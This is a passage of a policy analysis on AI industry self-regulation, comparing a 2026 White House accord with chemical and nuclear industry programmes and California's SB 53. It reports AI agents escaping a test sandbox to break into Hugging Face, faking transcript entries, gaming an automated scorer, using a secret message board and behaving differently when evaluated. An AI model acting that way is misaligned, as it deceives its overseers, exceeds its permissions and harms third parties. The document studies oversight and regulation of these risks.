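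The accord also leaves its most important terms undefined. It doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, what level of danger is unacceptable, or how quickly a company must fix a problem. The promise about hacking is unusually strong. Read literally, it would be broken if one more agent broke into somebody's website. No frontier developer could honestly guarantee that this won't happen, so the signatories presumably regard the promise as an aim.

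### "Morally binding"

Trump described the accord as "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who helped announce it, called it "a statement of principles" and said the commitments were voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing them. The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

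The signatories and their host disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only robust liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more sympathetic and saw an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

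Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that outsiders would lack the expertise to examine AI models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. METR's three specialists did find it hard to make sense of OpenAI's transcripts in six days. But the accord depends on outsiders being able to assess the companies' controls. If an auditor can do that for a company's board, a similar team could do it for a government.

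Trump also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that he did not mention the FTC, which is probably the federal agency best placed to act on the accord. The FTC could bring a deception case against a signatory that falsely told its customers it had an independent auditor, but not against one that simply ignored the accord.

### An overseer, and then some dates

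At the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, as well as a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced something called the Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
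- Emil Michael, the defence department's under secretary for research
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff.

It is not clear whether this is the committee of ten Trump had in mind. He told the force to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI, and to deal with the companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. He did not say that it could demand an auditor's report or declare a company in breach. Its main goal of keeping America ahead could also make it reluctant to do either, or to tell an American company to hold back its best model.

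Ferguson is in an odd position. Within two weeks of the announcement, his agency, the FTC, had sent demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the force deals with. The force might alert the FTC to broken promises, but it might equally give the companies a friendly way to reach the man investigating them.

The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On December 3 the task force met representatives of the six companies, who agreed that each would set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that misses the date faces no penalty. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors would therefore start work before the companies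 had settled the standards for the audits. The auditors could help write better standards, but a company could also choose an auditor likely to favor the standards it wants.

In the first week of December, none of the six companies appeared to have announced an auditor hired under the accord, and no reports had come out. Still, the accord's deadlines are an improvement over promises without them, because outsiders can tell when a company is late. On January 1, for example, a reporter can ask all six companies who their auditors are.

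The public can also read what the companies signed. An earlier voluntary framework came out of an August meeting at the White House between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The government kept that framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

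In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the Biden White House. Nine more companies had joined them by the following summer. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on society's greatest problems.

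A year later, for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection supplied details. All said they were testing new systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had let the British and American government institutes try their newest models. The companies had also set up bug bounties and watermarking tools. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said they had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Miller noted that none of the companies' updates contained the word "audit".

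Several of the critics at the time had worked for the companies. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, told senators she had learned on OpenAI's board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told them that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth".

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and other academics tested this more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero.

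Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so a zero means that outsiders have no evidence either way about whether a company guards its weights. Companies may have good reasons for this silence, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a security promise if they can never find out whether the company has kept it. The 2026 accord could do better here, because an auditor can inspect the defences in confidence and then say publicly whether they are adequate, provided that the company allows it.

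The companies also became less careful about the promise that Buchanan had praised. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, and published a report on it about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI had some basis for this, since the 2023 text covered only "significant" releases more powerful than the frontier of the time, but OpenAI itself decided which releases qualified.

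By then the Biden administration, which had collected the promises, had left office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back, and his administration showed little interest in whether companies were keeping their earlier promises, so they no longer had what Bovens calls a forum. The 2026 accord has the same weakness, because it depends on one president's attention and on a task force that he can dissolve by posting on social media.

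### What the companies promised in Seoul

The promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were fewer and more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

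The Seoul pledge clearly led more companies to publish frameworks. Only a few had one before the summit, and by December 2025 twelve did. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that published one after the summit. Without the pledge, laws that enforce a company's own framework would have had much less to enforce. Companies that cared about their image seem to have responded to a public deadline and a summit where absentees would be conspicuous.

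By the count of twelve companies with frameworks, eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among the companies that arrived at the Paris summit without one. Musk's xAI published a draft in time, but it applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and released Grok 4 in July before publishing the finished framework in August.

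Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also led to a dispute over the commitments made at the Seoul summit, where the companies had promised to be open about how they kept them and what part outsiders played. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promises. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model. Both sides could be right, because the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing results. No one could settle the dispute, because neither Britain nor South Korea, the summit's hosts, had set up a body to hear complaints.

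The promise to pause was the most demanding, and it fared worst. Few frameworks said when a company would pause, and Anthropic dropped its own commitment to do so in February 2026, citing its competitors. Nearly all of those competitors had also signed the Seoul text, so Anthropic was in effect saying that it did not expect them to keep it, and it may well have been right. But that makes Seoul a poor example of companies policing one another, because nobody enforced the shared promise and the company that had taken it most seriously was the one that felt exposed.

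### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have a joint body that could in principle police them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a few days after companies made the first promises to the White House, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is a nonprofit funded by its members. It holds workshops, publishes papers on how to test models and write safety frameworks, and has set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research by outsiders.

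Its most practical work is sharing information. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats from attackers, and worrying capabilities. This is useful because a trick that gets past one company's filters often works on another's. It could also have helped in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its incidents only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that OpenAI had not warned the other members earlier, or that it had and Anthropic did not investigate.

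The Forum does not inspect its members, rate them or announce when one has fallen short, but it was never meant to be a regulator. The accord promises regular meetings on standards, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have already been holding through the Forum since 2023, and Meta since 2024. Neither xAI nor Nvidia was among the Forum's first six members, so the new meetings may at least include more companies.

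Trump expects the companies to go further. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said, because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". This theory is reasonable, and there is some evidence on it from older industries.

### Responsible Care: the chemical industry

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them and that Congress would pass harsh laws. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to people living nearby.

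During its first decade or so, the programme relied mostly on members' own reports of their progress, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it is not known to have done so in those years.

King and Lenox compared the programme's members with non-members, using emissions figures that federal law requires factories to publish. The data covered about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. A programme without sanctions lets a company benefit from the group's reputation without making the improvements itself. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later found that the programme had tended to attract the more polluting companies, which had the most to gain from a better reputation.

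Companies that join may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the programme, which complicates the comparison. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used statistical methods that try to correct for this. They studied roughly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, weighting each plant's air pollution by its toxicity. Membership raised pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members were in effect roughly four years behind.

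In a companion paper on accidents, by contrast, the same two economists estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every hundred plants. The two findings are compatible. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment, kill its workers and make the news, so managers have good reasons to use whatever they can learn from other members. They have less reason to cut toxic emissions, which drift away and mostly harm strangers who can't tell which factory made them ill.

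AI companies may behave similarly. They have strong reasons to share tips on preventing failures that embarrass them, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. They have weaker reasons to spend money on preventing harms to outsiders that are hard to trace, such as those from a model that gives a little too much help to someone who wants to make a virus. Judging by Responsible Care, a pledge without sanctions might help prevent the embarrassing failures, but it would be unwise to rely on one to prevent the harms to outsiders.

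These results cover the programme before the mid-2000s, when the association began to require outside certification. The chemical industry itself seems to have concluded that self-reporting was not enough.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the companies that ran America's other reactors saw that another accident might end the whole industry. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

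INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other nuclear companies. It spends about two weeks watching operators work, reading records and interviewing staff. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO gives the grades to the company's chief executive and to the other companies' chief executives, whom it gathers once a year. Executives who have just heard that their plant is among the worst in the country have to sit with peers who could each lose a business if that plant has an accident. If a company's managers don't respond, INPO can write to its directors. A poor grade can also cost money, because the companies' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO.

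The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs up this system with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to order a reactor to shut down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then bluntly told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the chairman and president both soon left. After the NRC stepped in, INPO could use peer pressure to demand changes in how the company was run, as well as a fix for the immediate problem.

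American reactors became much more reliable after INPO was created. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down about seven times because something had gone wrong. By the 2000s many went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% two decades later. These improvements weren't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and electricity markets began to reward plants that ran without interruption. There is no group of American reactors outside INPO to compare with, as there was for the chemical plants King and Lenox studied.

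INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure inside. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's resident inspectors had caught the damage. The owner later paid tens of millions of dollars in penalties imposed by the government, not by its peers.

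INPO does not publish its grades. Its defenders argue that operators would be less frank with inspectors if the results might become public, much as companies worry about what they tell an accident board. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports requested by a campaign group. People who live near a reactor therefore have to trust that the industry judges itself strictly in private. This is tolerable because the NRC can see INPO's work and carries out its own public inspections.

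### What made the difference

The table compares the two programmes with the position of AI companies in early December 2026.

| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | General codes, which each company applied itself | Detailed, and the same for every plant | Four general steps, with control standards due in January |
| Inspection | None required | Teams from INPO and other companies every two years | An auditor of each company's choice, due by December 31 |
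| Who sees the results | The company and its association | Every chief executive, and the regulator | The company's own board |
| Cost of a bad result | Expulsion in theory | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, and the NRC | None under the accord |
| Regulator behind it | Yes, though not for the codes themselves | Yes, with the power to close a plant | No federal equivalent |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak in the early decades | Very strong |

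A company that breaks its promises would find it much harder to hide among the accord's six signatories than among the well over a hundred members Responsible Care had in the 1990s. After the Hugging Face attack, the FTC sent demands to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which suggests that one company's failure can cause trouble for its rivals. The same risk led nuclear companies to take an interest in how the others ran their plants.

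But a shared risk is not enough to make companies act. Chemical companies also feared that another Bhopal would hurt all of them, and most still left the work to others. The nuclear companies could act on their fear because their inspectors showed them which plant was the problem. Under the accord, Google will learn nothing about the state of OpenAI's controls unless OpenAI tells it. The simplest improvement would be to send each auditor's findings to the other five companies' boards, or at least to the government's task force.

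Competition is the main reason to expect the companies to refuse. In the 1980s, power companies mostly served separate regions, so an engineer from Ohio could tour a plant in Pennsylvania without anyone worrying about losing customers. An engineer from Google who toured OpenAI's training systems would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Antitrust law gives companies another reason to be careful, because a court might object if competitors agreed to punish one company or hold back its product. A shared inspectorate with its own permanent staff would reduce both problems, though the companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

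Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI models. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access may not reveal how they would otherwise behave. Nuclear plant staff also behave better when INPO inspects, but inspectors can still find a corroded pipe. An AI inspectorate would have to spend more of its time on checks that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether the company ran its tests, kept its logs and acted on its staff's warnings.

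There is also no insurer to charge frontier developers more for carelessness. The nuclear companies insured one another, so each had to pay toward the cost of another's accident. Frontier developers have no such arrangement, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An insurance pool that all six signatories had to join would give each a financial reason to care about the others' controls. It would be hard to set up because nobody knows how to estimate the cost of an AI disaster, although the nuclear companies also had very little data when they started theirs.

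Finally, when a nuclear company ignored its peers at INPO, they could expect a federal agency, the NRC, to close its plant, which gave the company a reason to listen to them. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would never stifle the growth of AI, so a signatory that ignores its auditor has little reason to expect the federal government to step in the same way.

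## California's SB 53: making a company's own safety policy enforceable

Companies that signed the White House accord face no penalty for ignoring it, but since January 1, 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek a fine from a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) created this power. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mission Local, the earlier bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

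### What a developer has to do

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

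SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law leaves the company to decide which tests to run, how much danger is too much, and when to hold a model back, but the state can penalize the company if it doesn't do what it decided.

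A large developer that violates its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a victim or campaign group has to persuade him to act.

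SB 53 is close to the "enforced self-regulation" that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but it omits their requirement that a public body first approve each firm's rules.

For each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could subpoena it.

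Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has promised in its framework to run a virus test before every release. If it skips the test, it has broken SB 53. The transparency report makes this harder to hide, because Tarn must either omit the test from the report, which a careful reader may notice, or invent a result, which is a separate violation. But the law does not delay the release. Tarn could also rewrite its framework the week before the release to make the test optional. It would then apparently break no promise by skipping the test, and would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

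### Reporting incidents to the state

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The office must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more information. The public can't obtain the report under California's public records law. Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

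Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The law expressly allows the state to share incident reports with the legislature and the federal government, but doesn't expressly allow it to share these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such restrictions in state laws confusing, since internal assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

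### Whether the Hugging Face break-in counted

The statute defines a critical safety incident in four ways, any one of which is enough:

1. **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so the break-in doesn't qualify.
2. **A catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, but the known damage came nowhere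 near the threshold.
3. **Loss of control.** This applies only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

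Only the deception clause could apply, and only if all of its conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions in July and found each one uncertain.

They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. METR provided better evidence in August, when it reported the faked transcript entries. The fakes it caught were small trials, but they count as deception under any ordinary definition. The agents were also trying to trick OpenAI's automatic scorer.

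There is more disagreement about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the text supports their reading. In the exception, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to test whether a model could break into a specified target, not whether it would deceive its developer, for example by falsifying its logs.

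The hardest condition to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from mass casualties, and they point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk. But about 700 agents cooperated for more than two days in an attack that most of them recognised as wrong. The law counts a large enough cyberattack as a catastrophe, and it's hard to think of much better evidence than this that such an attack has become more likely.

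The state disagreed. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. But METR had not yet published its findings about the faked entries, which came out on August 26. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and it doesn't appear to have changed its position.

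So OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report, though the case for a duty became stronger after METR published. The definition also requires a company to judge whether an incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it has to tell anyone, even though answering those questions is one of the main reasons to investigate.

A report would have added little here, because OpenAI soon published more than the law requires. The gap matters more for incidents that a company would rather not announce. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Reuters revealed the hijacking months later.

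### Employees who speak up

Outsiders can't easily see whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, so SB 53 relies heavily on employees to report problems. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. These staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

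An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report is not entitled to see it. At OpenAI in 2023, directors complained that they could not trust what the chief executive told them, and a channel like this would have given them another source of information.

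SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that AI agents have crashed one probably doesn't qualify. An older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, including a breach of SB 53, but the engineer would have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. This is a serious gap because companies write most of the rules themselves.

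SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to a short list of people, which does not include METR, journalists or other AI companies. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR. SB 53 might still help a researcher in his position who had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager, but it would not protect the conversations with METR.

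### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compares AI companies' safety policies with what they release. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seemed to require. House Democrats later asked about the model, a high-risk coding model. Gallagher argues the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, noting that OpenAI wrote of "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

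OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher writes that OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability, and that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. A court could settle the dispute only if the attorney general sued.

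After the Hugging Face attack, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that on a plain reading the models had reached the framework's highest cybersecurity level, "critical". Nathan Calvin of Encode agreed and asked whether OpenAI would put that level's safeguards in place before going further (Fortune, 2026). In August, OpenAI said that a different model, Astra, had reached the critical level, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls.

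The September allegation is simpler and concerns a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet legal requirements including SB 53. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. If a court treated each release as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

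OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and published the results.

This doesn't fully answer the complaint. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just highlighted. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which might satisfy its promise to assess the models. But it would still have to explain why its transparency reports left out the summaries of those assessments that SB 53 requires.

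California does not appear to have brought any action under SB 53, against OpenAI or anyone else. The first page of the California Attorney General's November lawsuit cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Under those older laws, the state can ask a judge to change how OpenAI runs its tests, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. The Attorney General could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

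### A reason to promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague safety policies. If a company promises to run six named tests before every release and to hold back any model that fails, the state can catch it breaking its word. An equally careful company that promises only to consider appropriate measures doesn't run that risk.

There is some evidence that companies are keeping binding commitments out of the policies that SB 53 makes enforceable. Anthropic endorsed the law, but shortly before it took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework that, according to Gallagher, defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Less than two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, with no obvious consequence under SB 53.

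In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. Under SB 53, xAI might have had to convince a judge of that explanation. The easiest way for a company to avoid this risk is to leave specific numbers out of its safety policy.

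The law also has no routine check on compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The fines are also small relative to company revenue. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, and at that rate the company would take in enough to cover the maximum penalty in about 26 minutes.

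The law's defenders reply that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The report acknowledges that California still needs better ways to evaluate companies and fuller information about serious incidents. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also argues for disclosure over rigid technical requirements, because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour.

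Publication also lets outsiders compare policies and embarrass the companies with weak ones. In February 2026, for example, Google released a version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think model that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Because Google had published a promise to run new evaluations after any material increase in performance, the Midas Project could ask where they were. Google first said the old evaluations still applied, then said it had done additional ones and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

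But a company can survive that sort of embarrassment quite easily. Publicity probably works best against a company that breaks a clear promise and worst against one that never made any. Minimum requirements would help, such as making companies name their tests and state what result would stop a release. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and no company writes the rules for its own audit.

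### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, and it wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this definition, since the agents reached customers' datasets. The definition might not cover agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, or that used a secret message board without attacking anybody.

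*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers by raising smaller rivals' costs. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't. But legislators could limit a new duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does by reserving most of its requirements for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI.

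California's legislature had only ten days to act on OpenAI's request before its session ended on August 31, and it does not appear to have amended SB 53. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists dozens of AI and privacy bills passed that day, including two on independent AI audits. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces new laws on workplace surveillance, healthcare and gene synthesis.

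SB 53 requires a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed in July.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't.

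| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

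The new office may matter more than the shorter deadline. It is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers, and it will publish yearly reports. It can also write regulations, whereas California's emergency office has no comparable authority to write detailed rules for AI companies. The higher penalty for repeat violations also follows the logic of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, although legislators originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

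According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's does. So if the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable under California's 15-day deadline, New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't cover it either. New York's office could issue guidance on what the deception clause means, but it can't change the statute. Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of loss of control and stolen models even when nobody gets hurt, and to give agencies the power to adjust the rules and investigate.

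### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override all three laws, because a valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the federal government creates a reporting system at least as strict as California's, SB 53 also allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to let companies comply with the federal system instead.

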